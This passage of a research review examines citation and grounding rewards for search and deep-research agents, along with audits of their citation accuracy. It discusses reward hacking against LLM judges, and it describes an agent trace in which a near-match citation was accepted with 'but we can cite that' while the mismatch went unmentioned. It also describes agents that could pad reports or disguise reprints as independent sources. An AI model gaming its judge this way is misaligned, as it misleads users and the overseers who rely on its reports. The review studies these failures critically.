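The first two rows don't have that problem, because neither agent was rewarded for supported statements. They show the same model before and after outcome training. Support fell, as it did for MedAgent-R1, but by only half a connected statement per question. A change in difficulty can't explain the fall, because all the agents answered these questions correctly. The agent may have checked fewer conditions or only reported fewer, since the judge looks for names only in the final response. It also made fewer tool calls, which suggests that it checked at least somewhat less.

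The comparison also covers at most 12.2% of BrowseComp, presumably the easier questions, because the supervised agent solved only that share within 64,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues report no error bars for the comparison.

### What the ablations leave out

Zhang and colleagues retrained the small model with parts of the method changed. These are average accuracies over the four benchmarks:

| Version | Average accuracy |
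|---|---|
| Full method | 36.6% |
| Statement score weighted 0.1 | 30.8% |
| Statement score weighted 0.5 | 32.4% |
| No check that the response names the entities | 34.3% |
| No check that statements connect to the answer | 31.9% |
| Statement score added for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

The last version did worse than outcome reward alone. In a group with few correct answers, a wrong but well-documented answer could score above the group's average, so training reinforced it.

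The connection check seems to matter more than the naming check. Sang and colleagues found something similar without training an agent. On BrowseComp, they counted the conditions on the longest path of evidence to the answer, and this count ranked a correct trace above a wrong one about 76% of the time. Counting the conditions that appeared anywhere in an agent's searches didn't help to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

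No ablation removes the citation check, and none measures whether the retrieved documents support the answers. An agent rewarded for naming every hidden entity, without having to cite anything, might have gained as much accuracy.

The accuracy gains carried over to open-ended research tasks. On DeepResearch Bench, which asks for long reports, the larger model scored 42.0 with C-GRPO, 39.3 with outcome reward and 37.5 with supervised training alone. These scores measure comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. They suggest that the agent became more thorough, but they don't measure whether its citations support its claims.

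### Citing for the judge

The language model that writes the statements receives only the question. This works for synthetic questions, which explicitly include every condition, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not suit questions with implicit requirements.

In a manual check of ten traces, the judge was right about 97.7% of 128 hidden entities and 95.1% of 164 statements. These are good results, but the traces came from the supervised agent, before any model had trained against the judge and could have learned to exploit its mistakes.

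Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this kind of learning by planting known flaws in a judge, which gave a bonus for an irrelevant feature such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the model learned to produce the feature while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. It generally learned to exploit a flaw sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. Citations that nearly match a condition probably appear in good answers too, so a judge that accepts them would be easy to exploit.

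The C-GRPO agent's successful answer to the spy question contains a near match of this kind. According to the question, the spy's husband blew his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers. The agent found an article in which an old acquaintance recognized him in Shanghai. It noticed the difference, wrote "but we can cite that", and concluded that it had covered everything. Its final response described the acquaintance accurately but didn't mention the mismatch, and Zhang and colleagues present the question as fully solved. One trace can't show that the reward caused this, but a lenient judge would encourage this sort of behaviour.

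The reward also leaves room for careless citation. The judge pools all the cited pages, so a page can support a statement even if the agent attached it to a different claim. The program reads at most 20 cited pages, to stop an agent from citing everything it found. The C-GRPO agent cited only 4.3 on average, so it apparently hadn't learned to cite indiscriminately. The judge doesn't check whether the cited pages are independent of one another. It also never checks claims that go beyond the prepared statements. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) raises this last objection to coverage rewards in general, and adds a second term for the share of a response that is both necessary and factually correct.

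### Unsupported or merely incomplete

An answer can still be supported when a condition is skipped. The cited page established that the Commission took over the Thousand Islands Parkway. The evidence that this was the road in question was incomplete, but the last two statements are nearly enough to identify it, since few highways have a scenic riverside stretch that became a separate road. A reader could reasonably accept the answer without evidence about the hospital.

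In the Ignatius answer, by contrast, the citations supported the claim that he is American, but nothing connected him to the spy. A statement giving the journalist's nationality would still pass all the checks, so this response would also get a low score above zero. The score therefore can't distinguish an incomplete argument from a baseless guess. Only the outcome reward does, and computing it requires the reference answer.

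A better test would be whether the supported conditions rule out every other candidate. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) defines a question along these lines, as a set of conditions that together leave one possible answer. It treats a shortcut, meaning an easier route that already identifies the answer, as a fault in the question, and builds training questions to avoid shortcuts. By that standard, an agent is not at fault for answering from two conditions if those two are enough to identify the answer.

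Many conditions in synthetic questions may be unnecessary in this sense. Luo and colleagues compared agents' traces with the factual claims that the question generator had used. The median correct trace contained retrieved support for 42% of the claims, and the median wrong trace for 26%. In one of their examples, one claim is that a writer published in the journal "Research in African Literatures", and another is that his research was related to Africa. An agent that found the first would hardly need to look for the second.

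### Citation recall and precision as rewards

Research reports have no single answer to connect the evidence to. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, therefore build the task from the evidence. A language model expands a topic into narrower questions, keeps the passages it finds for each, and then writes a research task and about seven scoring criteria from selected passages. An 8-billion-parameter agent earns:

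reward = 0.5 × criteria + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × number of searches

For the citation part, which Zhu and colleagues adapted from *DR Tulu* (2025), a program splits the report into claims. A judge then scores each one:

| Claim | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| With a citation | 1 if the cited text fully supports it, 0.5 if partly, 0 if not | 1 if the cited text is relevant, 0 if not |
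| Factual, without a citation | 0 | 1 |
| Needs no citation, such as a transition | 1 | 1 |

Recall measures whether a claim has the support it needs, and precision whether its citations are relevant. Each claim's score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

If a report contains one fully supported claim, one partly supported claim, one uncited fact and one transition, these score 1, 0.67, 0 and 1, for an average of 0.67. Unlike C-GRPO, this method checks each citation against the claim it is attached to and penalizes uncited facts that no criterion mentions.

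However, its definition of support is looser. Under the judge's instructions, a claim counts as fully supported if the text supports "most information" in it, and as partly supported even if the text contradicts a small portion of it. A claim that cites the right medical trial but misstates the size of the benefit could therefore earn 0.67. Transitions earn full marks, so padding a report with them raises the average. The F1 score determines only 12% of the total reward, because the rest of the citation part depends on things like whether the source numbers are valid and how evenly the citations are spread.

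On a benchmark of scientific questions, with a different judge from the one used in training, citations improved:

| 8B agent | Citation precision | Citation recall | Average score on three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with search | 53.7 | 40.3 | 40.6 |
| DeepRubric, supervised only | 83.9 | 61.4 | 60.8 |
| DeepRubric, after reinforcement learning | 91.5 | 72.2 | 68.3 |
| DR Tulu, 1,000 steps | 90.6 | 76.1 | 66.5 |
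| DR Tulu, 1,900 steps | 88.6 | 73.7 | 68.2 |

Most of the improvement came from supervised training on 200 examples. Reinforcement learning added 7.6 points of precision and 10.8 of recall. The ablations vary only the criteria, so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the citation reward. DR Tulu's longer run raised its average score but lowered both citation measures.

DeepRubric matched DR Tulu's average with about a thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its criteria, which they tested by changing three to five facts in each of 750 reports. The original scored higher than the altered version in 93.9% of pairs under criteria built from the evidence, compared with 86.8% under criteria written from the task and a search. However, the reports came from the agent trained on the evidence-based criteria, so they probably emphasized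 the facts that those criteria check.

People also compared 30 pairs of reports without knowing which agent wrote them. They preferred DeepRubric's factual support in 15 pairs and DR Tulu's in 7, with 8 ties. For citation quality, they preferred DeepRubric in 11 pairs and DR Tulu in 7, with 12 ties. These differences could be due to chance, and Zhu and colleagues treat them only as a sign that the automatic scores point in the right direction.

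## Correct, cited answers in a deployed search assistant

Two cited pages can look like independent confirmations of an answer when one copied the other. The citation reward in *Chaining the Evidence* can't detect such copying. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called Cross-Source Evidence Grounding (CSEG), which traces cited pages back to their origin and checks how an answer handles documents that disagree.

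They applied it to 256 logged traces from Yuanbao, a search assistant run by the Chinese company Tencent. Tencent's search infrastructure handles hundreds of millions of calls a day, according to TechNode's *Tencent opens Yuanbao Search to developers building AI models and agents* (2026). The traces came from reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. All 256 ended in a correct answer, and all contained citations, more than six each on average. Only a third passed the whole CSEG test:

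| Result | Traces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No valid citation for the main claim | 23 | 9.0% |
| Only one source | 4 | 1.6% |
| Several cited pages, all from one evidence root | 85 | 33.2% |
| Conflict among the documents, not mentioned | 32 | 12.5% |
| Conflict mentioned, but not which source held which position | 16 | 6.3% |
| Agreeing sources, but misstated | 9 | 3.5% |
| Sources weighed badly | 2 | 0.8% |
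| Passed every layer | 85 | 33.2% |

An evidence root is the original source of what a page reports about the main claim. Three news sites that reprint one agency story share one root. Zhao and colleagues call this false corroboration, and it was the most common failure.

They report that 112 traces (43.8%) failed in the first three rows of the table and call this a grounding gap. But only 23 of the 112 lacked a valid citation for the main claim. The other 89 cited at least one relevant page but lacked a second, independent source, so the figure mostly measures missing corroboration rather than missing support.

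The results on conflicts are more worrying. In 54 of the 144 traces that got past the first three rows, the retrieved documents disagreed about the main claim. The assistant didn't mention the disagreement in 32 of those traces and dealt with it fully in only 5. Disregarding the conflicting page may have been justified, since the answer was correct every time, but a reader who sees one confident answer has no reason to look for that page. SOAR, MedAgent-R1 and SearchAtlas don't report such a count.

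The sample is small, mainly Chinese and from one service, and Zhao and colleagues don't state who labelled it. They warn against applying the 43.8% to other systems.

### The six layers

CSEG is a decision tree. A judge receives the question, the retrieved documents and the final answer, and works through up to six layers:

1. **Citation:** does the main claim cite a retrieved document on the right subject?
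2. **Number of sources:** do at least two sources contribute support for the claim?
3. **Independence:** do the cited sources have at least two evidence roots between them?
4. **Conflict:** do the retrieved documents disagree about the claim, and if so, does the answer acknowledge it?
5. **Reporting:** if the sources agree, does the answer keep to their scope and conditions? If they conflict, does it state which source takes which position?
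6. **Weighing:** if the sources conflict, does the answer prefer the better evidence for a stated reason, or admit that it can't decide?

The judge stops at the first layer an answer fails and labels the trace with that layer's number. An answer that fails no layer gets a 7. The sixth layer applies only when the sources disagree. The audit used an earlier version that also applied it when they agreed, which affects one trace.

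Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with four traces that all answer "1945". An outcome reward would treat them alike. Suppose the question asks when the United Nations began, and one retrieved page gives 1942, the year in which the Allied governments first used the name in a joint declaration. An answer of 1945 could then get any of the seven labels:

| What the answer does | Label |
|---|---|
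| Cites nothing | 1 |
| Cites only the organization's own history page | 2 |
| Cites three articles that all copied that page | 3 |
| Cites two independent histories and ignores the page that gives 1942 | 4 |
| Adds that "some sources" give 1942 | 5 |
| Names the source for each date, but prefers 1945 on the word of an old blog | 6 |
| Names the source for each date, and prefers 1945 because the Charter took effect that year | 7 |

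If no page gave 1942, the two independent histories would be enough for a 7, provided the answer reported them accurately.

The audit's first layer deliberately passes any citation whose document exists and is on topic, even if the document doesn't fully support the claim. Zhao and colleagues explain that a stricter test would stop overstated answers before they reached the fifth layer, which is meant to catch them. As a result, the audit gives no overall rate of support. Only 90 traces reached the part of the fifth layer that checks whether an answer keeps to what agreeing sources establish, and 9 of those failed. The 85 traces with a single evidence root did not get that check.

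No layer tests dependence either. An assistant could recall 1945 from memory, attach two independent histories afterwards and get a 7.

### Building traces that fail in the right place

Zhao and colleagues wanted a judge efficient enough to score every rollout during training. Few natural traces reach the later layers, which makes them poor training data for such a judge. Labelling rollouts from the open model Qwen3-8B produced 2,636 examples of first-layer decisions but only 72 of decisions about whether an answer attributed conflicting positions. The Yuanbao audit contained only two failures at the sixth layer.

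They therefore built each trace to produce an intended result. They started from a real question and its retrieved documents, identified the main claim, and grouped the documents by evidence root. If the intended result needed a conflict or a redundant copy that the documents lacked, they added a document written to supply it. They then rewrote the answer so that it failed at the intended layer or passed every layer.

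Inserted documents can differ from the others in ways that a judge could learn to spot instead of reading them. In an early version, a simple rule based on date format, tidy text and short length found 90.5% of the inserted documents with no false alarms. Zhao and colleagues then matched each inserted document to the style of its neighbours, placed it at random, and added the same number of documents to every trace, after which the rule found none. They also noticed that about 81% of the answers built to fail at the sixth layer used emphatic or absolute language, so they required a neutral tone.

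The test set, CSEG-Bench, began with 1,856 traces. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored them again, and 1,718 got the intended result. Other frontier models then tried to reproduce each trace's full path through the tree, and human experts decided which traces to include. These steps removed another 558 and left 1,160, of which 468 rest on a single judge's agreement.

These checks make the labels more trustworthy but the test easier. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the last stage removes the hardest examples, which is why they skipped it for the training data. A judge's score on CSEG-Bench may therefore overstate how well the judge would do on difficult traces.

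With the same questions and the same amount of data, judges trained on the built traces were more accurate than judges trained on natural rollouts, by 12.6 percentage points at 4 billion parameters and 20.2 at 8 billion. Some of that advantage probably arises because Zhao and colleagues built the test traces in much the same way as the training traces. Further testing could show how much of it would remain on labelled natural traces.

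### How well judges follow the tree

Exact accuracy is the share of traces that a judge gives the correct label, from 1 to 7. For open models without special training, it ranged from 21.9% to 86.6%. The table compares the shortest and longest thinking settings that Zhao and colleagues tested for seven of these models.

| Judge | Shortest thinking | Longest thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 30.1% | 21.9% |
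| GPT-OSS-20B | 49.4% | 41.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.6% | 50.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.9% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.3% | 64.2% |
| Hy3 | 63.9% | 75.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.6% | 76.0% |

The best untrained judge, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 86.6% at its maximum setting.

Longer thinking made three of the seven judges worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it can lead a model that hasn't learned the tree to ignore the boundaries between layers, for example by failing an answer for overstatement at the first layer. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) gives a similar explanation for other judging tasks, where reasoning sometimes brought in irrelevant considerations. By contrast, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that thinking raised accuracy by about 10 points. However, it tested only small Qwen3 models, and thinking also helped the Qwen3 judge in the table. The effect seems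 to depend on the model family, so a developer would have to test it for each judge.

Zhao and colleagues trained their own judges, called CSEG-RM, in two stages. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on verdicts and explanations from Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with the correct verdict. This raised the smaller model's accuracy from 38.3% to 54.7%. Reinforcement learning on the correctness of each verdict then raised it to 83.9%. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 83.3%. The smaller judge uses about a sixth as many tokens as GLM-5.3-Flash, which makes it practical to run on every rollout.

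It is weakest, however, at the layer closest to ordinary support, which concerns whether an answer keeps to what agreeing sources establish. Its macro F1 (the average of its F1 scores for passes and failures) was 0.71 there, compared with 0.98 on whether an answer attributes conflicting positions to their sources. The gap makes some sense, since a missing attribution is easy to see, while an overstatement may result from one dropped qualification.

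Judging support is hard for other models too. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared eight LLM judges with human-reviewed labels on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many of them deliberately corrupted. The judges' agreement with the labels on factual support ranged from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.70. Among judges with similar F1 scores, some accepted more bad citations and others rejected more good ones. Training a search agent with one of these judges would reinforce that judge's bias.

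Human judgments aren't a perfectly reliable standard either. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), GPT-4o gave the same label as a person 56% of the time when the person started from scratch and 72% when the person edited an existing label. Most disagreements concerned partial support. When an independent person and a second model reviewed the disputed cases, they agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge.

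The choice of judge can also change a study's main result. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five automatic verifiers on the same agents' answers and found that the share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Much of that difference came from strict verifiers rejecting good citations. On a separate set with human labels, the strictest verifier accepted only a quarter of the claims people had judged supported. In *GroundedGEO* (2026), all three automatic judges failed a reliability standard set in advance, and the best local one had a kappa of 0.44 against a required 0.60. The differences in Zhao and colleagues' audit are large enough to remain despite a fair number of labelling errors, but its exact percentages are less reliable.

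### Training on the judge's labels

Zhao and colleagues then used the 4-billion-parameter judge as the only reward for a Qwen3-8B answering agent. The agent received a fixed set of documents for each question and wrote only the final answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the agent's answers to 512 questions from before training and after 200 training steps. The agent hadn't trained on these questions, although they had served as starting points for the judge's training data.

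| Label | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 186 | 20 |
| 2 | 42 | 4 |
| 3 | 123 | 172 |
| 4 | 63 | 110 |
| 5 | 53 | 123 |
| 6 | 20 | 33 |
| 7 | 25 | 50 |
| **Mean label** | **2.83** | **4.19** |
| **Labels 5–7** | **19.1%** | **40.2%** |

The largest change is in the first row. Before training, more than a third of the answers had no valid citation for the main claim, which may partly have been a formatting problem. In a related test, the smaller Qwen3-4B produced a citation marker in only 12 of 256 traces, although 74 contained a stated plan to cite. An agent that learns to write the markers can move from label 1 to label 3 or higher without getting better at reading its documents.

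Better compliance with the citation format could account for roughly two thirds of the reported improvement. If the newly cited answers had done only as well as those that already had citations, the overall mean would still have risen to about 3.77. Among answers with a valid citation, the mean label rose from 3.88 to 4.32, a much smaller gain than the overall one. Zhao and colleagues argue that the overall gain is more than format compliance, because labels 1 and 2 both became rarer and more answers reached the later layers. But more answers would reach the later layers simply because more now pass the first one.

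Source selection may have improved with training. Of the answers that cited several sources, 65% passed the independence layer after training, up from 57%. But the share of answers past the third layer that got a 7 stayed at about 16% (25 of 161 before training and 50 of 316 after). Training may have brought harder questions into the later layers, which would hide some improvement, but the figures don't show that the agent became better at handling conflicts.

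The judge's accuracy may matter for training. A less accurate judge, which skipped the fine-tuning stage and scored 73.5% on CSEG-Bench, also improved the agent, but by less. The resulting share of labels 5–7 was about ten percentage points lower according to the paper's text, but a caption gives the difference as about 10% in relative terms, which would be only four points. With 512 questions and one training run for each judge, a four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

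The reward did not measure whether answers were true, and the training prompts did not include reference answers. Zhao and colleagues claim an improvement in grounding but not in task performance. An answer that faithfully reports two independent but mistaken pages can get a 7. So can one that describes a conflict without resolving it, which is often the honest response but leaves the user without an answer. Zhao and colleagues recommend using CSEG alongside an outcome check. Until someone trains an agent on both, we won't know whether the gains in the labels come with a loss of accuracy.

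The choice of Gemini 3.1 Pro as the final judge also weakens the result. Zhao and colleagues call it independent, and it played no part in the agent's reward. That makes this a better check than the one in VERITAS, where the reward model also evaluated the results of training. But Gemini also helped decide which constructed traces had the correct label. If it tends to mistake copies for independent reports, for example, CSEG-Bench may give higher scores to judges that make the same mistake, and Gemini may then give the trained agent a higher score for exploiting it. In Leung and colleagues' comparison, Gemini's kappa for factual support was 0.615, near the middle of the eight judges. Human labels for even 100 of the answers would have helped.

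### The honest ceiling

Frozen retrieval limits the label some answers can get. Suppose every retrieved page that supports 1945 copied the same history page. The agent can't search for another source, so the best label it can honestly get is 3. Zhao and colleagues call this limit the honest ceiling.

The ceiling helps detect inflated scores. Any label above 3 on such a question must be a mistake, because the agent can't have cited two evidence roots when the documents contain only one. The judge may have counted reprints as separate reports, or the agent may have learned to describe them so that they look separate. The documents stay the same throughout training, so a rising share of labels above 3 on these questions would suggest that the agent was learning to mislead the judge.

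Zhao and colleagues define this check but don't report its results, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 2.83 to 4.19, if any, is inflated. The check also needs a reliable count of evidence roots for each question. If the judge that scores the answers also supplies that count, its mistakes could raise both the ceiling and the labels.

The ceiling also affects how to read low labels. After training, 172 answers had a label of 3. For some of them, the agent may have overlooked a better source, while others may have been the best possible answers to their questions.

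### When one source is enough

The independence layer has a sound purpose, because copying is common in news and language models don't account for it well. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, examined 200,000 English articles and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, which is a lower bound because many copies fell outside the sample. They also showed models false claims about invented people. When three outlets carried identical reports instead of one, the share of claims accepted rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after a single report. An assistant that cites several reprints could have a similar effect on its readers.

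One source can fully support a claim. The prompts for the CSEG judge rank official regulatory documents above every other kind of evidence, with a US drug approval letter as an example. Yet authority counts only at the sixth layer, and only when sources conflict. An answer that accurately cites the approval letter alone gets a 2. If it adds two news stories based on the letter, it gets a 3. If it also cites a separate investigation but wrongly claims that the drug is approved for all patients, it can get a 5.

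So the scale can rank a false, overstated answer above a true and fully documented one. When one body creates a fact, such as a law, a court ruling or a company's reported revenue, nearly every page about it will come from the same original source. More searching won't help with such facts, and a reward based on the labels could teach an agent to pad its answers with loosely related sources.

Most or all of the 85 Yuanbao answers with a single evidence root may count as supported under the definition used for the other studies, because they had already passed the second layer, which requires supporting content from at least two sources. Their extra citations suggested more confirmation than existed. This fault is worth measuring, but it is much milder than an invented finding or an ignored contradiction.

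Requiring independent sources can also make a system reject true claims. Metales and colleagues simulated a stream of news reports in which half of the true claims came from a single source. A rule that accepted a claim only after two apparently independent reports rejected all of these single-source claims. It still accepted 57% of the lies spread by copying, because the copy detector often missed at least one of ten copies and counted it as a new source. When informed in a note that three reports came from one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every claim about the invented people, including the true ones.

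The original source is difficult to find in any case. The detector that Metales and colleagues used matched 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the versions that language models had reworded. A second method, which looks for names and figures missing from the earlier report, caught most of the reworded versions but only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source. The CSEG judge looks for similar signs, such as identical numbers or a credit to the same agency, so it may have missed some copies among the Yuanbao citations. It could also wrongly treat two articles as copies if their reporters attended the same press conference and quoted the same figures.

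An agent that runs its own searches may respond in unexpected ways to a reward for finding independent sources. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GraphEcho*, trained a small agent to explore a network of linked evidence, rewarding it for reaching distinct origins and penalizing it for revisiting one or taking extra steps. Its accuracy on invented claims rose by 41.5 points, and it repeated itself far less, partly because it stopped early. When six origins were available, it reached about a third of them, while the untrained agent reached more than four fifths. On real scientific claims, it also repeated itself less, but its accuracy fell.

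## Long reports by deep research systems

A deep research system searches the web and writes a report, which can contain more than a hundred statements and dozens of links. Researchers split the report into claims, check each claim against the linked pages, and calculate the share that the pages support. That share depends on how the researchers split the text, which sentences they think a link covers, and which pages they can still open.

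Few of these audits bear directly on reinforcement learning. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested two systems trained with reinforcement learning, DR Tulu and QUEST-35B-RL. The auditors don't describe how the commercial systems were trained, and some of those systems may also have been trained with reinforcement learning. No audit compares a system before and after such training, so none can show that outcome rewards caused the faults it found. DR Tulu's reward included rubrics and citations, so it wasn't a plain outcome reward.

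### Citation accuracy and thoroughness

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, represent each report by two matrices, with a row for each statement and a column for each listed source. A cell in the citation matrix is 1 if the statement cites the source. A cell in the factual support matrix is 1 if an LLM judge finds that the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. Their worked example has seven statements and five sources:

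| Statement | Sources cited | Does the cited source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | Neither does |
| 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | No |
| 7 | None | – |

Four of the seven citations are accurate. The support matrix contains ten supporting pairs in total, including some that the report doesn't cite. This gives two scores:

citation accuracy = accurate citations / all citations = 4/7

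citation thoroughness = accurate citations / all supporting pairs = 4/10

Accuracy doesn't distinguish statement 3, which no listed source supports, from statement 6, which has support in a source it doesn't cite. Low thoroughness may not be a fault. Sources 1 and 4 both support statement 1, which cites only source 1, but a reader needs only one good citation to check it. Citing several copies of one story also raises thoroughness, because neither matrix records whether sources draw on the same original evidence.

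In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to several public systems. These are the results for the deep research modes, where "unsupported" is the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports:

| System | Unsupported | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| You.com Deep Research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 83.5% |
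| Gemini Deep Research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 9.1% |

Some of these figures are hard to believe. Perplexity's answers averaged about six citations, so a citation accuracy of 58% implies three or four accurate citations per answer. But only about seven of the roughly 30 statements in each answer were relevant, and if 97.5% of those had no support, nearly all the accurate citations must belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant, such as opening remarks. For GPT-5, the paper gives 87.5% for thoroughness, for the share of relevant statements and for the share of necessary sources, and 12.5% for unsupported statements, which would be a remarkable coincidence. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in the text but 50.3% in the table.

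The judge's labels correlated only moderately with people's labels (0.62 on 100 pairs). The audit is good evidence that many citations in these products were wrong in 2025, but it is not good evidence of how often each product's claims lacked support.

### Working links and unsupported claims

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 newer models in the same kind of research agent. For each claim-link pair, they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the claim's topic and whether it supported the claim. An LLM judged the last two.

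| Model | Questions with a cited report | Link works | Page relevant | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
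| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

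Links in these reports usually lead to pages on the right subject, but for most of the models, the linked page supports the claim only about half the time. Newer models weren't reliably better, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored far above Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.2 above GPT-5.4.

The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures whether the cited page supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Their way of assigning links may make the scores too low. When a citation ends a passage, their program applies it to every preceding uncited sentence in that passage. If the citation was for the last sentence only, the earlier sentences can fail because they have no citation of their own, not because the model misrepresented the page.

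The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper describes, because the percentages in the second column are possible with 30 questions per model but not with 130. If there were 30 per model, Pixtral Large produced only five cited reports.

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls. The table gives the share of citations whose page supported the claim:

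| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average decline was 42 percentage points (62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6), though the paper reports it as about 42%. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with more sources mixes up what each one contains.

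That may explain part of the decline, but more than half of GPT-5.4's decline came between 2 and 10 calls, when it can't have read very much. A model that searches more may also write more specific claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment doesn't control for this. The paper doesn't report the number of citations at each call limit. Reports written after two calls probably contain few citations, so the high starting values are uncertain.

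### When the judge can't see what the system saw

Onweller and colleagues fetch the cited pages after the system has written its report. By then a page may have changed, disappeared or started to block automated visitors. In the DeepTRACE audit, about 15% of links couldn't be read, and the researchers left those sources out of the support matrix. A claim supported only by a paywalled page would therefore count as unsupported.

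Missing pages can't explain GPT-5.4's low score in the newer study, because only one of its 2,159 link checks failed. Changed pages could explain some of it, but not much unless the links were checked long after the reports were written.

A judge may also see only part of a page. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words, for the relevance check. They don't say whether the support check had the same limit. If it did, the judge would have missed evidence in the middle of a long article or official document.

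A third difficulty is that a system may take a claim from one page and cite another. *DeepTRACE* can detect this only if the report lists the first page among its sources. *CompareDR* (2026) has its judge decide separately whether the cited page supports the claim and whether any of the available evidence does, which distinguishes a claim that is hard to check from one that may be baseless. Support from other sources doesn't change the verdict on the citation, and a page that couldn't be fetched doesn't count as a contradiction.

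### Faults across the whole trace

Where the trace is visible, researchers can also compare a claim with pages that the system read but never listed. Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, rebuilt traces from what each product displays on its website. They then divided the plans into single actions and the summaries and reports into single claims. They group the faults into four categories:

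- **Grounding:** a claim has no support in any retrieved document (fabrication), or has support only in documents it doesn't cite (misattribution).
- **Noise:** the system retrieved useful evidence but used less relevant evidence instead.
- **Intent:** an action departs from the user's request, or the system never addresses one of the request's conditions.
- **Propagation:** a later action builds on an earlier unsupported claim.

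Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 questions. They identify the six systems by product name, without versions.

| System | Fabrication | Misattribution | Noise score | Conditions never addressed | Actions built on a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0.28 | 18.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 0.31 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 0.39 | 18.4% | 0.2% |
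| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0.24 | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 0.48 | Not visible | Not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0.10 | 28.5% | 0.9% |

In four of the six systems, 22–23% of claims were fabricated or misattributed. Around half of those claims had support somewhere in the documents the system retrieved for Gemini, Perplexity and Qwen, and about a third did for OpenAI. An audit of only the cited pages would count all of these claims as unsupported.

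These rates don't describe ordinary use, because Zhan and colleagues chose 75 of the questions for provoking the most faults in two other research agents. They made the other 25 impossible to answer by changing a detail such as a date. Gemini recognized none of these 25 as impossible, while the Salesforce system recognized 80%. But the Salesforce system also answered none of the 25 short questions that did have an answer, so it seems to have been reluctant to answer at all.

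The noise score groups retrieved passages by topic and penalizes a system for ignoring large, relevant groups while using less relevant ones. A passage counts as used only if it supports one of the system's claims. A system can therefore lose points for reading a passage and rightly rejecting it, so this score is also not a fault rate.

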